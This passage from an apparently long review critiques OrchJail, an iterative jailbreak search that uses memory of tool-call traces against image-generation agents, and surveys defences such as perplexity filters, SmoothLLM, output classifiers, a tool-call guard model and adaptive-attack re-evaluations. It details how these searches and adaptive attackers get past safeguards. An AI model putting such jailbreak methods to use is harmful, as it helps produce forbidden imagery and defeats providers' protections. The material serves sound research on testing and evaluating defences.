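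The number of tries is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues give no query counts for Ring-A-Bell and DACA because, they say, neither method refines its prompts, so extra queries would not help. But DACA's helper can write a different version each time, and Deng and Chen produced 3,600 prompts from their 100 requests. On GenArtist, DACA succeeded on 46.77% of requests, apparently with one prompt each. If a second prompt had the same chance, independent of the first, at least one of the two would work 72% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since some requests are harder than others. OrchJail scored 73%, with an average of 12 queries per successful search. The published comparison therefore sets one try against many, the same fault Chouldechova and colleagues found in work on text models.

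The baselines also date from 2023 and 2024. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2026) and *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) present newer attacks on single image models. Chen and colleagues understandably left them out, since both came out within months of OrchJail, but this means that a lead over the "best baseline" is a lead over JailFuzzer and not over these newer attacks.

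### Propose, query, judge, revise

OrchJail first gives the helper the agent's list of tools and has it rewrite a request. It then sends the rewritten request to the agent and judges the response. If the agent refused, the helper revises the prompt to make acceptance more likely. If the agent drew a picture that does not match well enough, the helper revises the prompt to get a closer match.

Each revision produces three candidates. The helper scores each one from 0 to 1 on its chance of acceptance, how much of the original intent it keeps, and how likely it is to lead to the kind of tool use seen in earlier successes. OrchJail adds the three scores, sends the agent the candidate with the highest total and repeats the loop.

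OrchJail's main novelty is its memory of successful attacks. After each success, it stores the prompt, a summary of the tool-calling trace, and the helper's account of which parts of the wording went with which tool calls. Later revisions draw on the three most similar cases. Chen and colleagues call these accounts causal, but they instruct the helper not to claim true causality, and they call the same step "attribution" in their conference slides. They report no test of whether changing one phrase changes the trace, which a causal claim would need. The accounts could still be useful hints for a search.

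This memory also means that a success on one request can make the next easier, so 100 requests are not 100 independent trials. Dong and colleagues saw this effect in JailFuzzer, which performed better with a larger pool of requests. Chen and colleagues do not state the order in which OrchJail took the requests or whether its memory started empty. If the memory already held some successes, the reported totals may leave out the queries used to find them.

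### Results without added defences

The FID column covers the images from the one-time attacks. The last column, one-time success multiplied by re-use success, is the share of requests that yield a repeatable attack.

| Agent | Attack | One-time success | Re-use success | FID | Queries | Works again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenArtist | Ring-A-Bell | 49.62% | 91.51% | 228.18 | – | 45% |
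| | DACA | 46.77% | 89.73% | 219.43 | – | 42% |
| | SneakyPrompt | 57.12% | 92.14% | 167.75 | 15.43 | 53% |
| | JailFuzzer | 63.48% | 93.20% | 158.27 | 13.86 | 59% |
| | OrchJail | 72.63% | 96.26% | 156.26 | 12.15 | 70% |
| CREA | Ring-A-Bell | 46.09% | 62.86% | 226.16 | – | 29% |
| | DACA | 42.48% | 60.29% | 231.05 | – | 26% |
| | SneakyPrompt | 52.39% | 74.46% | 174.14 | 14.97 | 39% |
| | JailFuzzer | 56.10% | 69.84% | 167.50 | 15.17 | 39% |
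| | OrchJail | 66.27% | 79.11% | 160.73 | 13.73 | 52% |
| LayerCraft | Ring-A-Bell | 72.49% | 92.11% | 284.40 | – | 67% |
| | DACA | 69.94% | 100.00% | 271.84 | – | 70% |
| | SneakyPrompt | 78.94% | 94.46% | 263.89 | 9.73 | 75% |
| | JailFuzzer | 82.18% | 100.00% | 257.49 | 8.86 | 82% |
| | OrchJail | 91.68% | 100.00% | 241.31 | 7.23 | 92% |

OrchJail comes first or ties for first on every measure and every agent. Its average one-time success rate is 76.86%, which is 9.61 percentage points above JailFuzzer's. (The slides give the lead as 9.91 points, but the published rates don't add up to that.)

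With only 100 requests, a lead of this size on a single agent could easily be luck. If the two attacks' results were independent, the 9-point gap on GenArtist would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The gap on CREA is also within its margin, and the gap on LayerCraft is only slightly larger than its margin. Averaged over all three agents, the lead has a margin of about 7 points, so OrchJail is probably the better attack under these conditions. Both attacks used the same requests, so comparing them request by request could give a more precise answer, but Chen and colleagues published only the totals.

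The table also contains many percentages like 72.63%, although one search for each of 100 requests can only give whole numbers. Averaging over repeated runs could produce decimals, but Chen and colleagues describe no repeated runs and do not state what they divided by.

Measuring re-use success makes the most difference on CREA, where OrchJail's lead over JailFuzzer grows from 10 points to 13. Every attack was less repeatable there than on the other two agents. Several GPT-4o roles reinterpret the request on each run of CREA, which probably makes its output more variable. Averages can also hide differences between prompts. Deng and Chen resubmitted 180 successful DACA prompts to DALL·E 3 ten times each, and about half got through every time, while others got through only six or seven times. They had chosen the prompts partly for the quality of their images, so a random selection might have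 done worse.

These results don't show that tool use weakens an image generator's safeguards. When Dong and colleagues tested JailFuzzer on single models, its success rate was 100% against most of the filters they attached to Stable Diffusion and about 80% against DALL·E 3. Its success rate on the three agents was between 56% and 82%. Agents aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak, because the requests differed and the success thresholds may have too. To support their claim about a new risk, Chen and colleagues would also need to attack the agents' image tools without the planner, which they did not do.

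### What the ablations isolate

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method and run it again. Chen and colleagues tested three variants of OrchJail this way. They describe the differences but do not quantify them.

| Part removed | What replaced it | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rewrite | The original request | Slightly lower success, more queries |
| Trace summaries and explanations | No guidance from traces | Lowest success of the three variants |
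| Candidate scoring | A random choice among candidates | Most queries of the three variants |

Increasing the number of candidates per revision from one to three raised success and generally reduced the number of queries, while going from three to five made little difference.

OrchJail's first rewrites succeeded on only 5.27% of requests to GenArtist, 4.67% to CREA and 6.92% to LayerCraft, so nearly all of its successes came from later rounds. With the same helper and no feedback, DACA's prompts succeeded on GenArtist almost nine times as often as OrchJail's first attempts. DACA may be better at rewriting, or its rewrites may stray further from the request, which would fit its much higher FID.

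The variant without trace summaries bears most directly on the claim that orchestration matters, and it did worst, as Chen and colleagues would predict. However, removing the summaries and explanations also removes the guidance that revisions get from earlier successes, which can help even without traces. JailFuzzer stores no tool calls, yet Dong and colleagues found that its success on Stable Diffusion fell from 100% to 81.65% when they removed its memory. The OrchJail variant may therefore have done worst at least partly because it lost that guidance.

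JailFuzzer stores prompts but not traces, and it trails OrchJail by 9 or 10 points on the agents. This is some evidence that traces help, but the two methods also differ in their first rewrites and their scoring. A cleaner test would keep the stored prompts and swap the trace summaries between cases at random. If the success rate did not fall, the traces would not explain OrchJail's lead.

The same variant roughly indicates what an attacker could do against a product that hides its tool calls. Hiding them would presumably make OrchJail less effective, but the description alone is not enough to tell by how much.

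### Matching the prompt instead of the request

As printed, OrchJail's success test compares the picture with the reworded prompt, not with the original request. Write r for the original harmful request, p for the prompt the search actually sent, I(p) for the resulting picture and θ for the threshold on CLIP similarity. The condition that Chen and colleagues print is

cos(p, I(p)) ≥ θ.

SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer use

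cos(r, I(p)) ≥ 0.26.

Deng and Chen's data suggest how easily a milder prompt could pass OrchJail's version. As a reference point, they made pictures from 100 harmless prompts and found an average similarity of 0.274 between each picture and its own prompt. OrchJail calls its threshold empirical and does not give the value. If it used the same threshold as its predecessors and a comparable version of CLIP, a typical harmless picture compared with its own harmless prompt would count as a jailbreak.

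The formula may just be a notation error, since the revisions do aim for the original intent. But the scoring system makes drift likely whichever formula they used. It counts intent, chance of acceptance and the tool score equally, so a better chance of acceptance can outweigh a substantial loss of intent. In their worked example, the request describes an act of violence. The candidate closest to it scored 0.9 for intent and 0.1 for chance of acceptance, for a total of 1.6 with the tool score. The winning candidate scored 0.6 on each, for a total of 1.9 with the tool score, and its wording leaves out the violent act.

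Comparing the picture with the original request would fix only part of this, because the definition still wouldn't require the picture to be harmful. Dong and colleagues faced this problem when they tested JailFuzzer on systems that respond to a forbidden request with a similar but safe picture, which can pass the similarity test. They added automatic detectors of harmful content and continued the search until a detector found some. JailFuzzer still succeeded between 81% and 94% of the time. Tests of an agent whose planner softens requests without saying so would need the same check. In OpenAI's tests of its own image system, nearly all the pictures were safe, which shows how large the difference between getting a picture and getting a harmful one can be.

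Chen and colleagues show example pictures but report no human ratings. Without them, 72.63% is best read as the share of requests for which the agent drew something matching a prompt derived from the request. The share that produced a forbidden picture could be lower, perhaps much lower.

This weakness affects the ranking less if every attack faced the same test, but an attack that drifts more would still gain more from a lenient test. OrchJail's relatively low FID suggests that it did not drift the most.

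### Whether success costs fidelity

Chen and colleagues conclude that higher success rates do not come with lower image fidelity. This is mostly right as a comparison between attacks. On GenArtist, OrchJail's FID is more than 60 points below those of Ring-A-Bell and DACA, a gap far too large for small samples to explain.

On GenArtist, OrchJail's FID is 2.01 points better than JailFuzzer's, with no error bars. As a rough guide to the noise, each of the two attacks' FID differs by about 1 to 5 points between its one-time and re-use images, depending on the agent. By that standard, the lead on GenArtist is too small to be meaningful, the 7-point lead on CREA is suggestive and the 16-point lead on LayerCraft is probably real. OrchJail also leads by 4 to 8 points on the re-use images, so its pictures seem to resemble the reference set at least as closely as JailFuzzer's do.

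But one attack can beat another on both measures even if there is a trade-off between them within each attack. To check for that trade-off, a tester has to keep the attack fixed and vary how close a match it must achieve. Dong and colleagues did this with JailFuzzer on Stable Diffusion.

| Similarity threshold | Success | FID | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.22 | 100.00% | 120.75 | 4.05 |
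| 0.24 | 100.00% | 120.11 | 4.80 |
| 0.26 | 100.00% | 113.82 | 7.04 |
| 0.28 | 95.41% | 109.35 | 11.75 |
| 0.30 | 90.82% | 108.91 | 23.16 |

Getting closer pictures meant fewer successes and nearly six times as many queries. OrchJail very likely faces the same trade-off. Since its threshold is unknown, its success rate and query count can't be compared with those from studies outside this experiment.

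LayerCraft complicates the claim further because it has the highest success rate of the three agents and the worst FID under all five attacks. Its safeguards may let through many pictures that are only loosely related to the request, or its style may differ from that of the reference images, which came from Stable Diffusion. Dong and colleagues blamed style when JailFuzzer's pictures from DALL·E 3 had an FID of 294. One could separate the two explanations by running the original requests through LayerCraft with its safeguards switched off and using those pictures as the reference.

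### What a success costs

On GenArtist, OrchJail's successful searches took 1.71 fewer queries on average than JailFuzzer's. Chen and colleagues do not report how much the counts varied, but in Dong and colleagues' experiments the standard deviation was often larger than the average. If the standard deviations here are about equal to the averages, the margin of error on the difference is more than 4 queries, and the lead could be due to chance. But OrchJail also succeeded on more requests, presumably including some hard ones that JailFuzzer failed on, which would raise OrchJail's average.

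Failed searches also use queries, but counting them requires knowing the query budget. Chen and colleagues define one-time success "under a fixed query budget" but do not state the budget. JailFuzzer's original settings allow 4 queries in the first round and 10 in each of five more, or 54 in total. If every attack had that budget and every failed search used all of it, OrchJail on GenArtist would use 12.15 + 54 × 0.2737/0.7263, or about 32.5, queries per success.

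| Agent | SneakyPrompt | JailFuzzer | OrchJail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenArtist | 56.0 | 44.9 | 32.5 |
| CREA | 64.0 | 57.4 | 41.2 |
| LayerCraft | 24.1 | 20.6 | 12.1 |

OrchJail's lead over JailFuzzer on GenArtist grows from under 2 queries to about 12, because failed attempts account for most of the queries. With a budget of 20 queries, the figures would be 19.7 for OrchJail and 25.4 for JailFuzzer. OrchJail needs fewer queries at any shared budget, since it has both the lower average and the higher success rate, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the budget, which nobody outside the project knows. The SneakyPrompt figures are probably too high, because that search can stop early when it makes no progress. Yang and colleagues also set its limit at 60 queries rather than 54.

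The calculation assumes that the published averages cover only successful searches, as Chen and colleagues seem to define them. If the averages include failures, the figure per success is the average divided by the success rate, which gives 16.7 for OrchJail and 21.8 for JailFuzzer on GenArtist.

None of these figures include calls to the helper model. If writing the candidates and scoring them take one call each, a successful search with 12 queries involves roughly two dozen helper calls, counting the first rewrite and the explanation stored at the end. The helper is a free open model, so these calls mainly use computing time, but a stronger paid model would add a noticeable expense. Deng and Chen put the cost of one DACA prompt written by GPT-4 at 3.5 cents.

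Venkatesh and colleagues report that a full run of CREA takes three to five minutes on a data-centre graphics card. At 41 queries per success, OrchJail would need about two to three and a half hours to get one request past the agent, or less if the agent refused some queries early.

### What a replication would need

Chen and colleagues would resolve several of these doubts by publishing their settings: the query budget, the similarity threshold, the text they compared with each picture, the planner models, the number of runs, and the initial contents of the memory. If they also published the outcome and query count for every request, readers could compare results request by request and plot success against queries.

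Chen and colleagues' underlying data would also help resolve a discrepancy in a secondary result. They published 15 perplexity values, which measure how natural the attacks' prompts look to a language model. Nine of them match, to two decimal places, values that Dong and colleagues had published for other targets, and four of those nine belong to a different attack in the earlier work. So many matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. An editing mistake is possible, and the overlap does not by itself cast doubt on the success rates, but the perplexity values should not be used as evidence until someone has recalculated them.

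Besides keeping better records, a new experiment would need judges who don't know which attack made a picture to decide whether it is harmful and whether it fulfils the original request. Researchers should also report results by topic, because an average can hide large differences. In Deng and Chen's tests on DALL·E 3, DACA's success with different helpers ranged from 67% to 92% for crime but only from 23% to 45% for sexual content. DACA, Ring-A-Bell and the unmodified requests should each get as many tries as the searches do.

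Because of the memory, each search would also have to run several times from the start, with the requests in a different order each time. One pass of OrchJail through the 100 requests on CREA takes about 2,700 queries, given a budget of 54 queries per request and the published success rate. If each query were a full run of the agent, one pass would take six to nine days on one graphics card.

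## Defence tests: filters, smoothing, guard models and attackers who adapt

In the main OrchJail experiment, the agents had only their built-in safeguards. Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on GenArtist with two extra defences, a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM. Both date from 2023, when a leading automated attack added a string of gibberish to a harmful request. They are still common in tests, and *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), a study of attacks on text models, used both. But OrchJail's prompts are ordinary sentences, so neither defence was likely to hinder it much.

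### The perplexity filter

A language model assigns each token of a text a probability, given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for how improbable the text is. For a prompt of n tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a prompt has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is the inverse of that root, 10. A prompt in which every token had a probability of 0.1 would have the same perplexity.

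A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter lets all of those requests through. It detects only garbled text, and the model itself has to refuse harmful content.

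The filter detected garbled text very well. Jain and colleagues tested it on an attack by Zou and colleagues that searches for a 20-token suffix to stop a model from refusing. Without the filter, the attack succeeded between 4% and 96% of the time on five small open models, but at most 1% of its prompts got past the filter.

The filter can miss a short garbled stretch in a long prompt because it averages over the whole prompt. If 80 tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 60. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a version that checks every window of ten tokens.

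They then adapted the attack to the filter by searching for suffixes that were both effective and probable. The resulting prompts almost always passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and favouring probable text more strongly made the attack useless. A ten-token suffix did better, succeeding 52% of the time and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time. They concluded that the filter remained effective even when the attacker knew about it, at least against the search methods then available.

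Those methods built the suffix token by token, which made it hard to keep the suffix both effective and readable. A language model that rewrites the whole request avoids this problem because it produces probable text by default. OrchJail's helper model also has explicit instructions to write fluently.

The filter may also be a poor fit for image prompts, which people often write as lists of keywords. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports average perplexities of about 2,500 for two sets of risky prompts collected from users of image generators, and 86 for its own set, which a language model had polished into clear sentences. A few extreme prompts may account for much of that gap. Still, a threshold high enough to accept what users type might also accept a fair amount of gibberish.

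Even on ordinary text instructions, the basic filter wrongly rejected 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rate depended on which model calculated the perplexity, and reached 16% in the worst case. Jain and colleagues called false rejections on this scale untenable. If one request in 10,000 were a garbled attack and the basic filter caught them all, it would stop 100 attacks and about 63,000 harmless prompts in a million requests. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of refusing them, which seems the only sensible way to use the filter.

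### Altered copies and a majority vote

Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM, which exploits the way gibberish suffixes tend to stop working when a few of their characters change. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters each one, runs them all and goes with the majority outcome. One variant inserts random characters, another swaps characters for random ones, and a third ("patch") overwrites a run of consecutive characters. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* used six copies with 10% of the characters swapped.

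Suppose that each of six altered copies of a jailbreak succeeds independently with probability q, and that a tied vote counts as a failure for the attacker. The attack then needs at least four successes, which happens 1.7% of the time if q is 20% and 98% of the time if q is 90%. Voting is very effective against prompts that rarely work after being altered, but it slightly helps an attacker whose prompts nearly always do. Language models can usually read a sentence with some typing errors, so a fluent jailbreak will probably still work after being altered.

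The defence also needs a way to judge each copy's result, and Chen and colleagues describe a vote on whether each copy produced a successful jailbreak. A provider that could reliably recognise a successful jailbreak could block the picture without copies or a vote.

### OrchJail under both defences

| Defence on GenArtist | One-time success | FID | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 72.63% | 156.26 | 12.15 |
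| Perplexity filter | 72.63% | 159.41 | 13.05 |
| SmoothLLM (three variants) | 69.03–70.86% | 173.49–179.13 | 15.11–16.74 |

The perplexity filter did not change the success rate, and the small changes in FID and queries could easily be noise. Chen and colleagues set its threshold in the usual way, at the highest perplexity among the original 100 harmful requests. A single oddly worded request could therefore have made the filter very permissive.

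SmoothLLM lowered success by two to four percentage points. With 100 requests the margin of error is about 13 points, so this test can't show whether SmoothLLM stopped any attacks. Under SmoothLLM, queries rose by 24% to 38% and FID by 11% to 15%. The FID increase is probably real, because it was at least 17 FID points under every variant, while the one-time and re-use images in the main experiment differed by only about 1 to 5.

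The FID was probably higher because random typing errors changed details of the pictures. If so, SmoothLLM would also spoil pictures for people with harmless requests. Chen and colleagues tested no harmless requests, so they did not measure this or how often either defence would wrongly refuse one.

Chen and colleagues describe OrchJail as relatively robust to these defences, but they tested no other attack under them. Testing SneakyPrompt would have helped show whether the perplexity filter was working, because the filter should catch the invented words that SneakyPrompt inserts. Testing JailFuzzer would have shown whether OrchJail has any advantage over another attack that writes fluent prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that OrchJail's worst result under a defence, 69.03%, is still above JailFuzzer's 63.48% on the undefended agent, but that gap is within the margin of error and doesn't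 show how JailFuzzer would do against the same defences.

The choice of defences is a more serious limitation. Chen and colleagues are concerned about sequences of harmless steps, so the natural defences to test were a classifier on the finished picture and a guard that reads the whole trace. Instead, they tested two defences that work only on the user's prompt, and used only one of their three agents, GenArtist. They showed that two defences designed to catch gibberish do little against fluent prompts on that agent, which is a much weaker finding than that the attack withstands defences in general.

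### Filters on prompts and pictures

Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers on finished pictures, although their target was a single image model without a planner. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, thousands of risky prompts in 14 categories and generated two pictures per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one risky picture got through.

| Filter | All categories | Explicit sexual content | Bloody content |
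| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 67.6% |
| Keyword list (prompt) | 11.9% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Text classifier (prompt) | 24.7% | 1.3% | 26.1% |
| NSFW detector (picture) | 66.2% | 17.2% | 67.0% |
| Q16 (picture) | 51.0% | 83.4% | 18.0% |
| All four | 8.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% |

(For the text classifier, Zhang and colleagues print an overall figure of 17.0%, but their 14 category figures average 24.7%.)

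Of the two image classifiers, the NSFW detector catches most sexual pictures but almost no bloody ones, while Q16 does the reverse. Neither catches many pictures of company logos or political figures. Describing a defence only as "an output classifier" is therefore too vague, because the result depends heavily on what the classifier learned to recognise.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are easier to identify in prompts than in pictures. The keyword list is poor evidence for this because they tested it on the same prompts they used to build it. They had GPT-4o extract keywords from the benchmark's prompts, then listed the most frequent ones, plus every politician, logo and cartoon character named in the relevant categories. The text classifier's lead over both image classifiers is better evidence, since the text classifier existed before the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also tried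 attacks that reword the prompts, and some got past every filter, including all four combined.

The old target may also make filtering look easier than it now is. Without a filter, HiDream, a 2025 model not used to select the prompts, produced risky pictures for 90.3% of them, compared with 79.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow instructions better, including harmful ones.

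These filter results cover only risky prompts, so they give no false alarm rate. A list that blocks every named politician would presumably stop many harmless portraits too.

Zhang and colleagues did measure a loss of picture quality from defences that change the image model itself. Two of these, MACE and TRCE, retrain the model so that it can no longer draw certain things. In the test on copyrighted characters, the undefended model produced a risky picture for 82.6% of prompts. MACE cut this to 28.1%, but CLIP similarity (multiplied by 100 here), which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell sharply from 30.97 to 23.91. TRCE cut the risky share further, to 15.7%, and similarity fell only to 30.40. Zhang and colleagues describe a significant trade-off between protection and picture quality. But TRCE did better than MACE on both measures, so at least some of MACE's loss of quality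 comes from its method and is avoidable.

### Fifteen defences for models that read images

*OmniSafeBench-MM*, by Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), brings together 13 attacks, 15 defences and 18 models. The models take text and images and answer in text, so the harm lies in what they write. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and from 1 to 5 each for how well it matches the user's intent and how detailed it is. An attack succeeds only if the answer scores at least 3 on all three scales.

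Scoring detail and harmfulness separately helps distinguish a detailed answer from a harmful one. Under FigStep, an attack that presents the request as text in an image, GPT-5's answers averaged 3.70 for detail but only 1.76 for harmfulness, and the attack succeeded 4.20% of the time. A judge that counted detailed answers as compliance would have reported a much higher success rate.

The headline numbers make the defence tests look much larger than they are. The main results for 13 add-on defences come from tests on GPT-4o under four attacks. The table gives the attack success rates for some of these defences, with the average across the four attacks in the last column.

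| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.00% | 9.67% | 56.60% | 12.87% | 25.5% |
| QGuard (checks inputs) | 18.67% | 2.60% | 0.13% | 1.13% | 5.6% |
| MLLM-Protector (checks and rewrites answers) | 14.87% | 4.60% | 0.27% | 3.73% | 5.9% |
| AdaShield-S (adds to the prompt) | 9.07% | 1.27% | 37.93% | 1.40% | 12.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (checks answers) | 18.40% | 8.53% | 19.93% | 7.60% | 13.6% |
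| JailGuard (compares altered inputs) | 3.13% | 9.13% | 56.13% | 10.07% | 19.6% |
| ShieldLM (checks answers) | 21.07% | 9.07% | 56.27% | 7.20% | 23.4% |

QGuard and MLLM-Protector have by far the lowest average attack success rates, mainly because they almost eliminate MML, the strongest attack. Six of the 13 defences left MML's success rate above 55%, close to its undefended rate. JailGuard, which is related to SmoothLLM and compares a system's responses to altered versions of an input, was the best defence against CS-DJ but one of the worst against MML. A study that used only one of these attacks could make either QGuard or JailGuard look excellent or nearly useless, depending on the attack. Jia and colleagues are a little generous in places in their summary, where they credit ShieldLM with consistently low attack success rates even though MML succeeded against it 56.27% of the time.

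They also write that some defences reduce helpfulness as well as harm. But their defence tables contain only attack success rates, so they don't show how much QGuard or any other defence reduces helpfulness for ordinary users. QGuard might stop MML because it recognises the hidden request, or because it rejects anything in that unusual format, including a harmless puzzle. Testing harmless requests in the same formats would show which. Reporting the three scores under each defence would also help, because an answer that barely qualifies as harmful now counts the same as a complete guide to something catastrophic.

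Jia and colleagues tested the other two defences on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. Safety training with VLGuard cut HIMRD's success rate from 20.20% to 1.20% and FigStep's from 15.47% to zero. MML's rose from 0.67% to 1.13%, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the training may have created a new weakness. The percentages are consistent with a set of 1,500 prompts, which would make the increase about seven answers, and it could well be chance.

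### Checking each tool call

TS-Guard, the guard model in *ToolSafe* (January 2026), checks each tool call before it runs. It reads the user's request, the record of earlier steps and the proposed call. It then writes a short analysis before judging whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a planted instruction, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. Because it reads the earlier steps, it could in principle detect harm that builds up over several calls.

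When TS-Guard flags a problem, the system can either end the run or send the analysis back to the agent and let it try again. The table compares these two options for an agent running GPT-4o. The harmful requests come from AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for agents, and the score measures how much of the harmful work the agent completed. The injection tests come from AgentDojo, a set of harmless tasks with planted instructions.

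| Set-up | Harmful requests refused | Harmful task score | Injected tasks completed | User tasks completed under injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | 62.50% | 23.53 | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| Guard ends the run | 96.59% | 4.28 | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| Guard sends feedback | 94.32% | 6.03 | 1.16% | 42.78% |

Both set-ups prevented most of the harm, but the one that ends the run also filters inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ending the run from that of giving feedback. Under injection, ending the run lost some of the user's work, while feedback let the agent drop the planted instruction and carry on. The agent with feedback completed more of the users' tasks than the unguarded agent did. With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent's model, giving the agent the full analysis instead of only the safety rating raised refusals of harmful requests from 79.54% to 95.45%.

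The gain in completed tasks matters little for jailbreaks, because a user who asks for something harmful has no harmless task for the agent to return to. Ending the run also worked slightly better than feedback on the harmful requests. Feedback could even help an attacker who can see the trace, because it explains what the guard objected to.

These results also don't show how TS-Guard affects users who aren't under attack, because *ToolSafe* measured innocent tasks only with an injection present. Its separate detection test gives some indication. Annotators labelled 206 of the 731 steps in the AgentHarm logs safe and the rest controversial or unsafe. TS-Guard caught 96.95% of the controversial and unsafe steps and classified 84.81% of all steps correctly, which implies that it flagged about 95 of the 206 safe ones, or 46%. Many of those may come from the early part of a harmful task, where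 a false alarm does no damage. The same calculation gives only 7% for the AgentDojo logs, where the user's own task is innocent. GPT-4o, used as a guard on those logs, caught every unsafe step but also flagged 62% of the safe ones.

A guard like this would be worth testing against OrchJail. It might still be less reliable when the attacker has made the request sound innocent, because every later tool call would then appear to fit the user's purpose. The guard also adds some delay because it has to run before each call.

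### Why old attacks flatter new defences

The attacks in *ToolSafe*'s benchmarks don't change in response to TS-Guard. Testing against fixed attacks is common, but it tends to make a defence look better than it is. Designers can study the published attacks beforehand and often train on them, so a defence may learn to recognise those examples without being able to stop new ones. The perplexity filter shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It stopped nearly all of the gibberish it was designed for but had no visible effect on OrchJail.

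In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, drawing on automated searches and human attackers, and let the attackers revise their attempts based on the results. They also checked successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring system.

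| Defence | Threat | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RPO | Jailbreak | Protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | Model training | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Protective prompt | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Injection | Model training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection | Detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Injection | Detector | 71% |
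| MELON | Injection | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The remaining two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, also target injection, and the attacks got past them in every case. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to mislead defended agents. Together, the participants beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of the challenges.

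These results are striking, but only two of the 12 defences target jailbreaks, and none of the tests involved making images. The automated attack on the detectors also had access to their confidence scores, which a real product could keep hidden.

Some of the increase may come from persistence rather than adaptation. The automated attack that Nasr and colleagues used on both jailbreak defences had 32 sessions of five tries for each goal. If each of the 160 tries had an independent 1% chance of success, the attack would achieve about 80% of its goals even without adapting. Comparing the attack with plain repetition would show how much adaptation contributed. The distinction matters less to a provider, which has to deal with persistent attackers either way.

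*Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 study of defences that monitor a model's internal activity, says safety claims are credible only if the defences have been tested against attackers who adapt. It cites an experiment in which Schwinn and Geisler changed an attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers in three ways and reached 100% success on both released models. That attack needs access to a model's internal representations, so it does not threaten closed products. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) found that lightweight filters reduced simple attacks on several open models, but that long prompts with a lot of reasoning consistently got through.

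*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later test in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defence set-ups, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for systems with a precise rule to enforce, because the developer knows exactly which secrets the filter must look for, whereas a filter for forbidden pictures has to detect harm in images that nobody has seen before.

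### Defences that only raise the cost

Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence can still be worth having if a determined attacker can beat it, as long as it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. The attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations. Nasr and colleagues take a stricter view. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of graphics cards can break it within a day, but they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

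Which view is right depends on the attacker. A provider probably sees far more people who give up after five refusals than well-funded groups. But successful prompts can be reused: on the undefended GenArtist, 96% of OrchJail's worked again. If that held under a defence, one person could run the search and everyone else could use the result, so making the search harder would offer little lasting protection.

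If we count failed searches and assume the same 54-query budget as before, SmoothLLM would raise the number of queries OrchJail needs per success on GenArtist from 32.5 to between 37 and 41. If the defence used six copies of each prompt, the provider would have to run the agent six times for every request from every user. That is a very poor trade-off for the provider, though it might be better if SmoothLLM were used only on prompts that another check had flagged.

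To show that a defence is worth using, researchers would need to run the same attacker with and without it, and let the attacker adapt in both cases. They could then plot success against queries, and report the other resources the attacker used, to show how much harder the defence makes each success. In the same study, they would have to send ordinary requests through the defence and report how many it refused, how much worse the results were and how much longer they took. If a defence raised the number of queries needed for a success from 30 to 3,000 and refused one harmless request in 10,000, most providers would want it, even if an attacker with unlimited resources could always get through.

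Jain and colleagues came closest to this design. They gave the attacker knowledge of the filter, fixed the attacker's computing budget and counted the ordinary prompts that the filter rejected. A useful next step would be to repeat their experiment on an agent that makes images, with an attacker that writes fluent prompts.

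## Fixed test sets run on commercial image generators and editors

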